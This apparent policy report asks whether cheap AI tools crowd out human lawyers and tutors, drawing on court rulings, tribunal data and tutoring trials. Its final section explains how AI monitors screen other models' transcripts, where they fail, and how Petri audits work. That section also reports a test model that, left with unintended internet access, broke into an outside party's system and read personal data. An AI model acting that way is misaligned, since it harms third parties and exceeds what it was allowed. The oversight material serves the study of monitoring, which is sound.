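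By then the government had gone further. Since May 2021, most people injured in a crash have been unable to sue. ICBC's staff decide what care and lost income to pay for, regardless of who was at fault, and anyone who disagrees can go to the tribunal. *No-Fault, Motor Vehicle Accidents, and The Civil Resolution Tribunal* (Cumming, 2024) quotes David Eby, then attorney general, promising better care by "removing expensive lawyers and legal fees from the system". New motor vehicle cases in the province's Supreme Court fell 76%, from 23,789 in 2018 to 5,633 in 2022.

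People may still bring a lawyer to the tribunal for these disputes, but few do. Cumming examined 263 of the tribunal's decisions on motor vehicle claims and found that only 18 claimants against ICBC (7%) had a lawyer formally representing them. ICBC won 73% of the cases, claimants won 17%, and the rest had mixed results. In disputes over benefits for injured people, ICBC won 29 of 32.

Cumming argues that ICBC has a large advantage because it has its own lawyers and fights these cases all the time, while most injured people are fighting their first. An easy-to-use website does little to change that. The older court cases fit this explanation. In a sample of 23 from 2018, all but one of the claimants had a lawyer, and ICBC won 13% of the cases while claimants won 35%. In the most similar tribunal cases, ICBC won 60% and claimants won 25%.

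These figures do not prove that people lost because they had no lawyer. The court sample is tiny, and about half the tribunal cases in the full sample did not involve an injury. Most motor vehicle disputes also ended in a settlement or withdrawal before a decision. If ICBC settled its weakest cases, it would win most of the rest even against good lawyers.

### Did the tribunal make it easier to remove lawyers?

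The tribunal existed before the province changed its injury system, so the order of events is at least consistent with crowding out. Eby told the legislature that the tribunal would be cheaper, quicker and more efficient than the courts. That made it easier to defend a system with far fewer lawyers.

But ICBC's losses gave the government a strong reason to act anyway. The consultants' report compared several insurance models, drawing on the experience of other places. The province could have chosen a model without lawsuits even if it had to send disputes to an ordinary tribunal. The online tribunal probably did more to justify the change than to cause it.

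| | English civil courts | British Columbia small claims and condominium disputes | British Columbia injury claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| What came first | Cuts to legal aid | The online tribunal | The tribunal, then the insurer's large losses and the reforms |
| Where money moved | Legal aid fell by a third, and sales of courts helped pay for reform | More went to the tribunal, but not enough to match demand | The government sought to spend less on lawyers and lawsuits and more on care, and to lower premiums |
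| Who objected | Judges, lawyers, charities, police and court staff | Some users, and lawyers at first | Trial lawyers |
| People who still do the work | Judges and court staff, with far fewer public counters | Case managers and adjudicators, with lawyers in the background | Insurance staff and adjudicators, with few lawyers |

People lost legal representation mainly where a public body could save a lot of money. In England, the justice ministry paid for legal aid from its own budget. In British Columbia, the public insurer paid for injury claims. Few people in the province hired lawyers for small disputes, so the government had little to save by removing them, and the tribunal even brought some lawyers new clients.

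## Can self-help tools become a reason to deny people a lawyer?

In the United States, tools simpler than AI have already become a reason to deny people a lawyer. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that a state may jail a parent over unpaid child support without providing a lawyer, if the other parent has none either and the court uses cheaper safeguards such as a notice and a form. The ruling predates AI legal tools, but a state could use the same reasoning to argue that a chatbot is enough.

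### A father without a lawyer

A South Carolina family court ordered Michael Turner to pay Rebecca Rogers $51.73 a week to support their child. Turner kept falling behind, and judges held him in contempt five times in three years. The fifth time, he spent six months in jail. When he came back to court in January 2008, he owed $5,728.76. Neither he nor Rogers had a lawyer, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Turner v. Rogers* (2011).

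Jail for civil contempt is meant to make people obey an order, so a judge may not use it against someone who cannot obey. Turner's hearing therefore depended on whether he could pay. The judge asked if he had anything to say. Turner said he had gone back to drugs after his release, then broken his back and applied for disability benefits. The judge asked nothing about his income and sentenced him to 12 months. The printed order had a line for recording whether Turner was able to pay, but the judge left it unmarked.

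A lawyer could have objected to the missing finding. Turner got a volunteer lawyer only after he was jailed. He then appealed, arguing that the Constitution had entitled him to a lawyer at the hearing. He had served his whole sentence by the time South Carolina's highest court rejected the claim.

Earlier cases gave Turner some hope. In *Lassiter v. Department of Social Services* (1981), the Supreme Court refused to guarantee lawyers to parents facing the loss of their parental rights. But it limited any presumption of a right to counsel to people who could lose their physical liberty, as Turner could. Courts in New Jersey, Michigan and Delaware had already found a federal right to a lawyer in child support cases like his.

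### Four safeguards in place of a lawyer

All nine justices rejected an automatic right to a lawyer in these cases. But a majority of five held that if the state provides no lawyer, it must have other ways to make the hearing fair. The U.S. Supreme Court listed four "substitute procedural safeguards":

1. The court tells the parent that ability to pay is a critical issue.
2. It uses a form, or something equivalent, to collect information about the parent's finances.
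3. It lets the parent respond to questions and statements about those finances at the hearing.
4. It expressly finds that the parent is able to pay.

The majority ruled that jailing Turner had violated the Constitution because he had received neither a lawyer nor these safeguards. It rejected his argument that he had a right to a lawyer.

The majority gave three reasons. Whether a parent can pay is often a fairly simple question. A lawyer for Turner alone would have put Rogers at a disadvantage and might have delayed money her child needed. The four safeguards together could greatly reduce the risk of jailing someone by mistake. The majority did not decide what the Constitution requires when a parent owes the money to the state, which probably has a lawyer, or when a case is unusually complex.

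The ruling treats the listed safeguards as sufficient in place of a lawyer, but half of them depend on a judge, who has to hear the parent's answers and make a finding about ability to pay. At Turner's own hearing, the form had a printed line about ability to pay, but the judge ignored it. An AI tool could explain that ability to pay is the key question and fill in the financial form, but it could not do the judge's part.

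### How a better form weakens the claim to a lawyer

To reach its decision, the majority used a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about the termination of disability benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court held there that judges should consider three factors:

- **The private interest.** What does the person stand to lose?
- **The risk of error.** How likely is the current procedure to take it away by mistake, and how much would another safeguard reduce that risk?
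- **The government's interest.** How much money and administrative work would the other safeguard require?

A self-help tool affects the second factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that courts wrongly jail 30% of parents who have no help, 15% of those who get good forms and 10% of those who have a lawyer. A lawyer reduces the risk by 20 percentage points if parents would otherwise have no help, but by only 5 points if they would otherwise have the forms.

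| | Without forms | With forms |
|---|---|---|
| Parents wrongly jailed per 1,000 without lawyers | 300 | 150 |
| Parents wrongly jailed per 1,000 with lawyers | 100 | 100 |
| Mistakes that lawyers prevent | 200 | 50 |
| Cost per mistake prevented, at $1,000 a lawyer | $5,000 | $20,000 |

The lawyers are as effective as before and jail does the same harm, but preventing each mistake now costs four times as much. The same subtraction led the hypothetical tenants' group to give up its campaign once its members had a letter-writing tool.

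Judges weigh the three factors without putting numbers on them, and the majority in *Turner* had no error rates for forms or lawyers. The example shows only which way a better substitute would move a court's decision.

It also shows that a substitute does the most damage when judges think it works much better than it does. If the forms reduced the risk only to 25%, lawyers would still prevent 150 mistakes per 1,000 cases, but a court that wrongly believed the 15% figure would think lawyers prevented only 50. If the forms matched lawyers at 10%, refusing to provide a lawyer would cause no extra mistakes.

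### A cheaper route to fairness

Some legal scholars welcomed the ruling. Barton and Bibas (2012), in *Triaging Appointed-Counsel Funding and Pro Se Access to Justice*, argued that money for lawyers is scarce and should go mostly to criminal cases. They wanted courts to become simple enough for people to use alone, and thought lawyers could make some cases slower, more complex and even less fair. Bibas had argued the case against Turner in the Supreme Court, and Barton had filed a brief on the same side.

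Their main evidence comes from criminal courts. Poor defendants have had a right to a state-funded lawyer since *Gideon v. Wainwright* in 1963, but states have never paid for enough of them. In *Beyond Gideon*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast Proof Over Precedent, Bibas described lawyers with 1,000 or 2,000 minor criminal cases a year. He also recalled that when New Jersey's courts required lawyers for parents facing jail over child support, officials gave up the threat of jail rather than pay for the lawyers, and many mothers lost a way to collect what they were owed.

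Richard Zorza, who coordinated a national network on self-represented litigants, was also hopeful, but for a different reason. Zorza (2012) read *Turner v. Rogers* as requiring courts to do more. The constitutional guarantee behind the decision applies to almost every serious civil case, so a judge could no longer assume it was fair to sit silently while someone struggled. Courts could meet this requirement cheaply with plain-language forms, help desks and judges who ask questions. Zorza still thought a judge should appoint a lawyer if nothing else would make a case fair.

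This reading is persuasive in the case of people who had no lawyer before *Turner*. The ruling gave them a claim to four protections that many had not been getting, and it gave states that refused to provide lawyers a reason to improve their hearings.

### A do-it-yourself defense

Other scholars doubted that the safeguards would protect anyone. Gross (2013), in *The True Benefits of Counsel*, compared them to a "Do-It-Yourself" guide for people facing up to a year in jail. Gross also pointed out that a civil court may now jail a poor defendant for a year without having offered a lawyer, while a criminal court may not do so for even one day.

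Stacy Brustin, who represented parents in child support cases in Washington, D.C., objected that the justices had no evidence that fill-in-the-blank forms lead to fair hearings. In *Making Turner a Reality*, she reports that about 98% of people sued over paternity or child support there had no lawyer. The city's attorney general brought almost all the cases, so a parent without a lawyer usually faced an experienced government lawyer. Many parents lost the right to challenge the court's authority over them because they did not know they had to raise the issue.

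Brustin considered a project at the D.C. court a real alternative safeguard, and did not conclude that every parent needs a lawyer for a whole case. The project offered people information, brief advice or a lawyer for the day, depending on what they needed. This took far more work than handing out a form, and lawyers did much of it.

John Pollock and Michael Greco answered Barton and Bibas in *It's Not Triage if the Patient Bleeds Out* (2012). They argued that campaigners wanted a much narrower right than their critics claimed, and that the failures of criminal defense did not justify weak protection in civil cases.

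Engler (2013), in *Turner v. Rogers and the Essential Role of the Courts*, reported that scholars also feared states would take away lawyers they already provided, but concluded that *Turner* might be a loss for the right to counsel but a win for access to justice. The fear had a legal basis because *Turner* overrode earlier rulings that the federal Constitution always requires a lawyer in such cases. A state that wanted to keep providing one when neither parent had a lawyer would have to rely on its own law.

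### Do the substitutes work?

Jim Greiner, who directs Harvard's Access to Justice Lab, runs randomized trials of legal help. On his show, Proof Over Precedent, he said he knew of no good evidence that any service short of full representation by a lawyer works in civil cases. His lab had spent years developing self-help materials based on psychology and communication research, and found no benefit from those either. He acknowledged that many people read the evidence differently and that nobody has run randomized trials of some services, including lawyers for the day.

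If Greiner is right, the forms in the invented example might leave the risk of error close to 30%, and a lawyer would still reduce that risk by nearly the full 20 points. That would undermine the ruling's reliance on forms, though not necessarily its reliance on judges who ask good questions and make careful findings.

But full representation does not always help either. In a randomized study of Tennessee evictions that Greiner described, lawyers made a difference only while they could get clients onto a rent assistance program. State law gave tenants who had not paid their rent almost no defense, so once the assistance ran out, lawyers could do little for them.

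Bibas responded that researchers had tested self-help materials in courts designed for lawyers. A leaflet cannot teach someone the rules of evidence, but it might be enough in a court that did not require them. Barton was less sure that changing the rules would solve the problem. In debt collection courts, he found that even when California required collectors to provide more proof of a debt, the results varied widely by county.

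### AI makes the substitute stronger

Unlike a leaflet or a paper form, an AI assistant can answer questions. A state could give one to every parent facing a contempt hearing. It would explain in the parent's own language why ability to pay matters, ask about wages, rent and medical bills, flag inconsistent answers, and produce a completed form with the right documents attached. The state's lawyers could plausibly argue that this is much better than the form the Supreme Court had in mind. To defeat that argument, a parent would have to show what the assistant missed, which is hard to do without a lawyer.

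Such a tool might also affect the cases that *Turner* left open. The justices suggested that a parent might have a stronger claim to a lawyer when the opponent is the government, because the two sides would be so unequal. A state could reply that its AI assistant makes them more equal. That argument is an inference from the ruling's logic. A judge could reject it because an assistant cannot cross-examine a witness or speak for the parent at a hearing.

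Bibas, now a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, told the podcast Proof Over Precedent that he saw "tremendous hope" in AI tools, some of them "already better than a fraction of the lawyers who appear before me". He wanted courts to design their procedures around AI that would guide people through each step. He was talking about redesigning courts, and his remarks do not show how he would rule if someone asked for a lawyer. An opinion or budget memo that cited an AI tool as a reason to refuse lawyers would be much stronger evidence of crowding out.

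People who want to help tenants can supply arguments for spending less on lawyers. Sateesh Nori, a strategist who advises legal aid groups on technology, promotes tools such as Roxanne, a housing chatbot that has served more than 5,000 users, and Depositron, which writes letters demanding the return of security deposits. Nori argues in *Contrapposto* that there will never be enough public interest lawyers to meet the need, and that these tools serve people who would otherwise get no help. Nori wants to send scarce lawyers to the cases where they make the most difference, but an official looking for savings could leave out that proposal and repeat only the claim that hiring lawyers will never close the gap.

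### Legal aid lawyers expect the argument

The New York State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Access to Justice in 2025* (2026) urges legal aid groups to resist "do more with less staff" narratives and to collect figures showing that AI improves their work without replacing people. It also advises against making AI the only way to get help. It names no funder who has used AI to justify a cut, so it is better evidence that lawyers fear such cuts than that they have happened.

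Their caution also has practical reasons. In the association's survey of 206 legal services staff in early 2025, 67% worried about inaccurate results, and nearly nine in ten used AI slightly or not at all. Both figures are old for such a fast-moving technology. A more lasting concern is that a tool may miss a client's other needs. A client who asks the time of a court date may also need child care, a ride or protection from a violent partner. A skilled intake worker can find this out by asking follow-up questions, whereas a chatbot may just give the time.

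Alexander Horwitz, the chief operating officer of Legal Services NYC, therefore told the association that the group would use AI internally but not offer it to clients for now. Other groups have gone further. Kristen Sonday, whose company Paladin makes software for volunteer legal work, cited a Tennessee project that used AI to prepare petitions to clear criminal records. The project cleared 324 charges for 98 people in one day.

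Sonday warned of a "two-tiered system" in which legal aid groups with money use AI to help many more people while others fall behind. Clients could be divided in a similar way if those who can pay get a lawyer who uses AI and everyone else gets only the AI. This second divide would do more to weaken political pressure for access to lawyers, because people who have lawyers would have little reason to campaign for those who don't.

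The most direct report of crowding out in the NYSBA document concerns captions rather than legal advice. It quotes a report on AI and people with disabilities by a New York City Bar Association task force on AI and digital technologies, which found that people now take AI captions for granted and that human captioners have become harder to get in some situations. The quoted passage gives no figures. The task force wanted people to be able to choose a human service that is as convenient, cheap and quick as the automated one. That standard is demanding because the human service must be fast as well as available, and one that takes six weeks to arrive is of little use to someone with a legal hearing on Monday.

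### What the 92% figure counts

*The 2022 Justice Gap Study* (2022) found that low-income Americans get no legal help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. The study was published by the Legal Services Corporation (LSC), which distributes federal money to legal aid groups. Almost everyone in this debate cites the figure, and many cite it incorrectly.

The 92% figure is a share of problems, not people, and it includes problems for which someone got some help but not enough. Nori presents it as 92% of people "who never get a lawyer at all". *LSC says $2 billion needed*, the Legal Services Corporation's April 2026 appeal for funding, also uses the figure imprecisely, dropping the word "substantial" and applying the 92% to all civil legal problems.

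Almost any tool would be an improvement for people who got no legal help at all. But some of the 92% covers problems where a person already had advice, or a lawyer for part of the case, and needed more help. A chatbot that repeats the advice adds little for them, and it could do harm if it became a reason not to provide the additional help.

People also asked for legal help with only 25% of their substantial problems, and they got enough help with at most about a third of those. For the other 75%, a tool that helps people recognize a legal problem could be valuable, but it might also send more of them to legal aid offices that are already full and turned away 49% of eligible requests.

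The survey dates from 2021, before AI chatbots became popular, so it cannot show whether they have narrowed the gap. The rise from 86% in 2017 does not prove that the gap grew, either. Legal Services Corporation's *Low-Income Americans Face Immense Justice Gap* acknowledges that the two studies used slightly different methods.

Even without AI, political pressure for lawyers may be weak because many people think they already have a right to one. Legal Services Corporation's *More than Half of Americans Mistakenly Think They Have a Right* reports that in a July 2024 poll of 2,096 adults, more than half wrongly believed they had a right to a lawyer in every civil case. A free tool from a court or city could make that mistake more common if people took it for the legal help they believed the state owed them.

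But advocates are still pushing for legal aid funding. In June 2026, the top lawyers of 132 corporations asked Congress to fully fund the Legal Services Corporation, according to *132 Corporate General Counsel Urge Congress* (2026), a statement from NLADA, a national legal aid association. A free chatbot would not satisfy these lawyers, so their support may last even if clients' support fades.

### Eviction laws spread after the ruling

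*Triaging Appointed-Counsel Funding and Pro Se Access to Justice* called *Turner* the "death blow" to hopes that federal courts would create a general right to counsel in civil cases. The wider campaign continued after the ruling. New York City passed the first right-to-counsel law for tenants facing eviction in 2017, and Washington became the first state to pass one in 2021. More than 20 cities, counties and states now have such laws. Detroit's program also came after the ruling.

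The spread of these laws suggests that a court's approval of cheap substitutes is not enough to end demand for lawyers. Engler had predicted in 2013 that state courts, legislatures and local campaigns would matter more than the Supreme Court. But the evidence is limited. The laws cover evictions, while *Turner* was a child support case, and more places might have acted if it had gone the other way. Most of the laws also passed before AI could give tenants useful answers.

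The eviction laws are harder to satisfy without a lawyer than the Constitution is. Due process requires a fair hearing, so a state can argue that a cheaper method makes the hearing fair enough. That argument fails under a law that promises tenants a lawyer, however good the AI tool is. To provide only the tool, the state or city would have to change the law or fail to fund it.

Barton told Proof Over Precedent that he had no objection to a legislature paying for eviction lawyers, though he would rather spend the money on tenants' rent. The Tennessee study gives that view some support. A city weighing the cost of its program therefore has at least three options: lawyers, rent assistance and a cheap AI tool. Officials can choose among them in an ordinary budget vote, without proving to a judge that the tool is good enough.

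## Is AI tutoring taking the place of paid human tutors?

Few laws promise a student a tutor, so a government can usually end tutoring by letting its budget run out. England and the United States both did this in 2024, for reasons that had little to do with AI. England's government now plans AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils, and many American school districts want tutoring that costs less than hiring people. AI could make the cuts easier to leave in place.

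### What human tutors achieve and cost

Researchers usually measure the effect of tutoring in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores spread around the average. In *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (2020), Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan pooled 96 randomized trials and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations. That gain would move a student from the middle of the ranking to above about 64% of other students.

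Large tutoring programs tend to have smaller effects. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pooled 265 trials and found that effects in the trials most like a large American school program were only a third to a half as big as in the full set. If the 2020 average shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 0.12 to 0.19 standard deviations, enough to lift the middle student above 55% to 57% of others. A national AI tutor would also have to work in ordinary schools, so this is the fairer standard for judging it.

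Human tutoring is expensive because a tutor has to be present for every hour. In the last year of England's National Tutoring Programme, mainstream schools could spend up to £18 an hour on each pupil, so a typical 15-hour course cost up to £270.

### England's subsidy runs out

England launched the program in November 2020 to help pupils catch up after school closures. The government paid 75% of the cost in the first year and 50% in the last, and stopped paying in summer 2024, according to Tes' *‘Most schools’ to cut tutoring owing to cost*. It had planned to pay only 25% in the final year. Ministers raised the share without adding money, apparently because they expected schools to want less tutoring, as Schools Week's *Ministers abandon hope of Johnson’s six million tutoring target* reported.

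Department for Education figures show that the number of tutoring courses pupils received fell from 2.2 million in 2021–22 to 2.1 million in 2022–23 and 1.5 million in 2023–24. More than four in ten schools stayed out of the subsidized program in its final year, according to Schools Week's *Over 4 in 10 schools snub tutoring in final year of subsidies*. Paul Whiteman, who led the school leaders' union NAHT, blamed severe financial pressures and the lower subsidy. Ministers had also taken back £134 million in tutoring money that schools had left unspent the year before, and used it to help fund teachers' pay.

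School leaders told two sets of researchers that tutoring was helping and that they wanted to continue it, but most expected it to be unsustainable without the subsidy.

The subsidy began to shrink before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the program was a temporary response to the pandemic from the start. Tight school budgets and the cost of teachers' pay are enough to explain why the program ended, so this was not a case of AI crowding out human tutors.

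### An AI tutor for 450,000 pupils

Seventeen months after the subsidy ended, a different government announced AI tutoring tools that could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. Schools should have them by the end of 2027, according to the Department for Education's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* (2026). The department's main reason was fairness, since wealthier families can buy private tutoring that poorer ones cannot afford.

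Ministers said repeatedly that AI would not replace teachers. The tools would complement "high-quality face-to-face teaching", and Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, promised they would never replace the human connection a great teacher provides. Nobody made the same promise about tutors, and Phillipson said AI could take tutoring "from a privilege of the lucky few, to every child who needs it". The announcement did not mention the National Tutoring Programme, which had paid human tutors to do much the same job.

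The department also wrote that one-to-one tutoring can speed up a pupil's learning by around five months. That estimate comes from research on human tutoring, so for AI tutoring it is the government's hope, not a measured result. Experts quoted in Chantler-Hicks (2026), *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, described the evidence on AI tutoring as "in its infancy".

So far the plan is cheap. *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, offered £300,000 each to up to eight organizations, a total of £2.4 million. The government chose eight in June, including Google, but PA Consulting later replaced it, as Kenney (2026) reported in *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools*. The contracts pay only for research and development. The official contract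 notice, Find Tender's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, leaves buying the tools to a separate process.

A 15-hour course of human tutoring for each of 450,000 pupils would cost £121.5 million a year at the old maximum rate, slightly less than the unspent money that ministers took back. One-to-one lessons could cost more, because many pupils in the old program shared a tutor. A national government could still afford tutoring on this scale if it made it a priority. If ministers reject it and cite the AI tools as a reason, that will be much better evidence of crowding out than anything in the record so far.

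### American relief money had a deadline

Congress gave American schools about $190 billion in pandemic relief in 2020 and 2021. The largest part was $122 billion approved in March 2021. Districts had to spend at least a fifth of their share of it on making up for lost learning, and many hired tutors. They had to commit this money by the end of September 2024. That deadline followed from a law passed before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot have caused the money to expire. A federal rule bars districts from using school grants to replace local money, but it did not protect the tutoring because it does not require anyone to replace a federal grant that has ended.

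Many school districts are looking for cheaper ways to maintain or expand tutoring than hiring people, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). *Research on AI Tutoring*, from the National Student Support Accelerator, a tutoring research center at Stanford, warns that states and districts are buying AI tools faster than researchers can find out which ones work.

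Each district makes its own decision, so the United States has no single plan to compare with England's. Some districts have resisted. LA School Report quotes an official whose district tells teachers that any extra help for struggling students "has to come from a human teacher".

### AI that helps the tutor

Tutor CoPilot, a tool developed at Stanford, suggests to a human tutor how to respond when a student makes a mistake, but the tutor still runs the session. In a randomized trial with about 900 tutors and 1,800 students, students whose tutors could use the tool were 10% more likely to pass the short assessments in their math sessions than students whose tutors could not, according to the National Student Support Accelerator. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year.

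Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* that AI support for human tutors can help less experienced and lower-rated tutors most. A district could use this support to get better teaching from its current tutors or to hire cheaper ones.

### AI that a tutor supervises

Google and Eedi, a British math platform, tested a different arrangement in five UK secondary schools. An AI model called LearnLM drafted messages to students, and a qualified teacher approved, edited or replaced each one before the student saw it. The LearnLM Team and Eedi's *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes the trial, which involved 17 tutors and 165 students aged 13 to 15.

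When students answered a question incorrectly, some got a prewritten hint and the others entered a text chat. For the chats, the platform randomly assigned a tutor either to write the messages alone or to supervise LearnLM.

| Help after a wrong answer | Correct on a second try | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
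| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

After sessions with supervised LearnLM, students did 5.5 percentage points better on the next topic than after sessions with human tutors alone, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The same student could get a human tutor in one session and LearnLM in the next, so the trial can't measure the effect of months with either.

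The tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages unchanged, and a later review found only five factual errors. Tutors most often stepped in because of pacing. LearnLM kept asking probing questions after students had lost patience, and one tutor said that students "lost complete interest in the question". The tutors' most important contribution may be knowing when to stop, which an error count does not measure.

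Fourteen of the 17 tutors chose the ability to support several students at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. The trial did not rigorously measure how many more students a tutor could handle, though an informal test afterward also suggested an increase.

A larger trial followed in 2026, with 1,525 students in 10 schools, according to Eedi's *Launched*. Each student received the same kind of help throughout, and an independent math test measured the results. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) describes four groups: standard material without a tutor, a human tutor alone, and two versions of supervised AI. No group used unsupervised AI, so even this trial cannot show what would happen if a school dismissed the supervisors.

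### AI on its own

The most thorough test of AI tutoring without a human tutor used Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the nonprofit Khan Academy. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where randomly chosen students used Khan Academy and Khanmigo during daily remedial math sessions. Oreopoulos also worked on the 2020 review of human tutoring.

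Over a school year, students offered the program gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, roughly half of what a large human tutoring program might achieve. Students gain about as much from Khan Academy's practice exercises without an AI tutor, so the AI tutor, Khanmigo, may have added little. Almost all the students (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

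In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy founder Sal Khan focuses on a different figure from the trial, the estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations from a full year of active participation. That would match the gain from a large human tutoring program, but only in schools that can get students to take part all year. A school leader deciding whether to buy the program should expect the smaller gain, because that estimate includes students who don't take part all year.

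Younger children used AI even less. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two randomized trials of an AI reading platform. Nearly half of the children left to use it alone never did, although they had time set aside for it, and the rest averaged 2 to 5 minutes a week. Among other children, who had an adult beside them to encourage but not teach them, use rose by 1 to 4 minutes a week, still far too little to test whether the platform could teach them to read.

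Maths-Whizz, a program that adjusts its lessons to each pupil, produced about one extra month of progress in a trial in 63 English primary schools, according to the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds education research. Pupils used it for an average of 32 minutes a week, on top of their normal lessons.

Few studies compare an AI tutor directly with a human one. On December 1, 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reported that AI taught math quickly and mostly accurately, but less effectively than one-to-one human tutors did. Ennion and McLellan randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 to work on hard math problems with a human tutor, an AI tutor or an internet search. In a commentary on *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, Downes (2026) noted that students found the work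 easier with a human.

The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies that could show whether AI in education caused an effect, up from 20 in its previous review. Many tested models that developers have since surpassed. Better models may explain material more clearly, but that will not help students who never ask them questions.

The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* describes three more trials planned in England for 2027. They will compare guided AI with ordinary AI, with usual homework support or with no AI. None will compare AI with a human tutor, so they may not answer the question that matters most for tutors' jobs.

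### Which arrangement makes cuts easiest to defend?

Each arrangement could help an official justify a different kind of saving:

| Arrangement | What the human tutor still does | Saving it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the tutor | Teaches every session | Cheaper, less experienced tutors |
| AI writes and a tutor supervises | Checks every message | Fewer tutors, each with more students |
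| AI alone | Nothing | No paid tutors at all |

Supervised AI is the best argument for cutting some tutors. Suppose 40 students need help at once and a tutor can manage four chats alone or eight with AI. A school could then cut its tutors from ten to five and truthfully say that a qualified person still checks every message. It could also cite a trial in which students did at least as well with supervised AI. But tutors with twice as many chats might check each message less carefully, which the trial did not test.

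AI tutoring without human tutors saves the most money but has the weakest results. An official who wanted to replace good tutors with Khanmigo would have to explain why students should accept a smaller gain. This is much less of a problem once the tutors have gone, as in England, where ministers can compare an AI tutor with no tutor at all and even a small gain is an improvement. Access figures also make a tool look more successful than it is. A district could report that 96% of students had used an AI tutor without mentioning how rarely they asked it for help.

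### Tutors and unions change their demands

NAHT and school leaders talked mainly about money in 2024, but the public response to England's AI plan in 2026 was mostly about using the tools safely. After the announcement, a union leader said in The Independent's *AI tutoring to be introduced across UK schools* that AI should "never replace face-to-face interaction". *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that in June tutors asked the government to consult them before it introduced the tools, because they feared a lack of human oversight and risks to children's safety.

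The Tutor Trust, a charity that provides human tutors, welcomed the plan as an "investment in tuition" and was pleased that ministers recognized the power of tutoring. It also set out conditions for using AI well. The charity depends on public support for tutoring, so it has good reason to be polite about a government plan. But if both the charity and the government count AI tools as investment in tutoring, campaigners will find it harder to argue that the government has stopped investing.

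Advocacy for human tutors therefore continued, but the demands shifted from funding toward consultation, oversight and safety. These statements are too few to show whether campaigning weakened overall. AI may not have caused the shift, since the subsidy had already ended and journalists were asking people about an AI plan. A better test would be to compare what unions and charities asked for in their budget submissions before and after January 2026.

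American researchers have argued more directly for keeping human tutors. The National Student Support Accelerator tells schools to choose AI that supports tutors over AI that replaces them, and Burns (2026) also argues in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* that AI should work alongside human tutors.

Supporters of AI tutoring mostly agree that human tutors are effective, but argue that there will never be enough of them. Third Space Learning's *From Traditional Tutoring to AI Tutoring* makes this case for Skye, an AI tutor that speaks with pupils. The company has provided one-to-one online math tutoring for more than a decade. It says that many schools can no longer provide as much traditional tutoring as they need, and that it did not create Skye to replace teachers or tutors. But a company that can sell AI tutoring to schools with little money has less reason to lobby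 for subsidies that cover only human tutors. If other tutoring companies also start selling AI tutoring, human tutors could lose some of their best-organized allies.

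## How good is AI at overseeing other AI?

In Google and Eedi's tutoring trial, a teacher checked every message an AI model wrote before a student saw it. AI companies can't have people check everything their models produce, so they increasingly use AI to do it. On common, well-defined problems, AI reviewers often do at least as well as people, sometimes for less than five cents a case. Researchers know much less about how well AI reviewers catch rare, serious failures, and several reviewers may all miss the same failure.

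### From the first flag to a human decision

An AI monitor is a model that reads a transcript of what another model did. The transcript may include the other model's answers, its written reasoning and its actions, such as running a command. The monitor scores each transcript for signs of trouble, and the most worrying transcripts go to a person.

In January 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on a hacking exercise. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up. It then broke into an outside party's system and read one person's personal information. Anthropic discovered this months later, in several steps:

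1. In July, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts, relying on a search by AI agents. The scan found three similar incidents but missed a set of transcripts that included this one.
2. In August, Anthropic came across the missing set while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Scanning the set revealed the fourth incident.
3. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%.
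4. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.
5. Anthropic notified the affected party. It judged the incident less worrying than the other three, largely because the model had tried to stop, and METR will investigate it too.

AI made a search of this size possible, but the gap in the first scan came to light only because Anthropic was preparing files for an outside investigator.

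Anthropic also monitors its staff's everyday use of its models. According to its April 2026 risk report, one monitor flags about 1% of the traffic it reads. A second stage discards 95% of those flags as likely false alarms and summarizes the rest. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week and report anything strange to colleagues, who decide how thoroughly to investigate. As a test, staff hid five transcripts of staged bad behavior in a day's traffic, and the second stage passed on four. But it did not pass on two real incidents in which a model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, although the first stage had flagged both.

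### Testing a model before release

Unlike monitoring, which examines what a model has already done, an audit tries to provoke bad behavior in advance. To use Petri, an auditing tool Anthropic released in 2025, a researcher describes what to look for, such as deception. An AI auditor then simulates a realistic situation and holds a long conversation with the model under test. Other AI models score these conversations, and people read the most worrying ones. The first trial covered 14 models and 111 scenarios.

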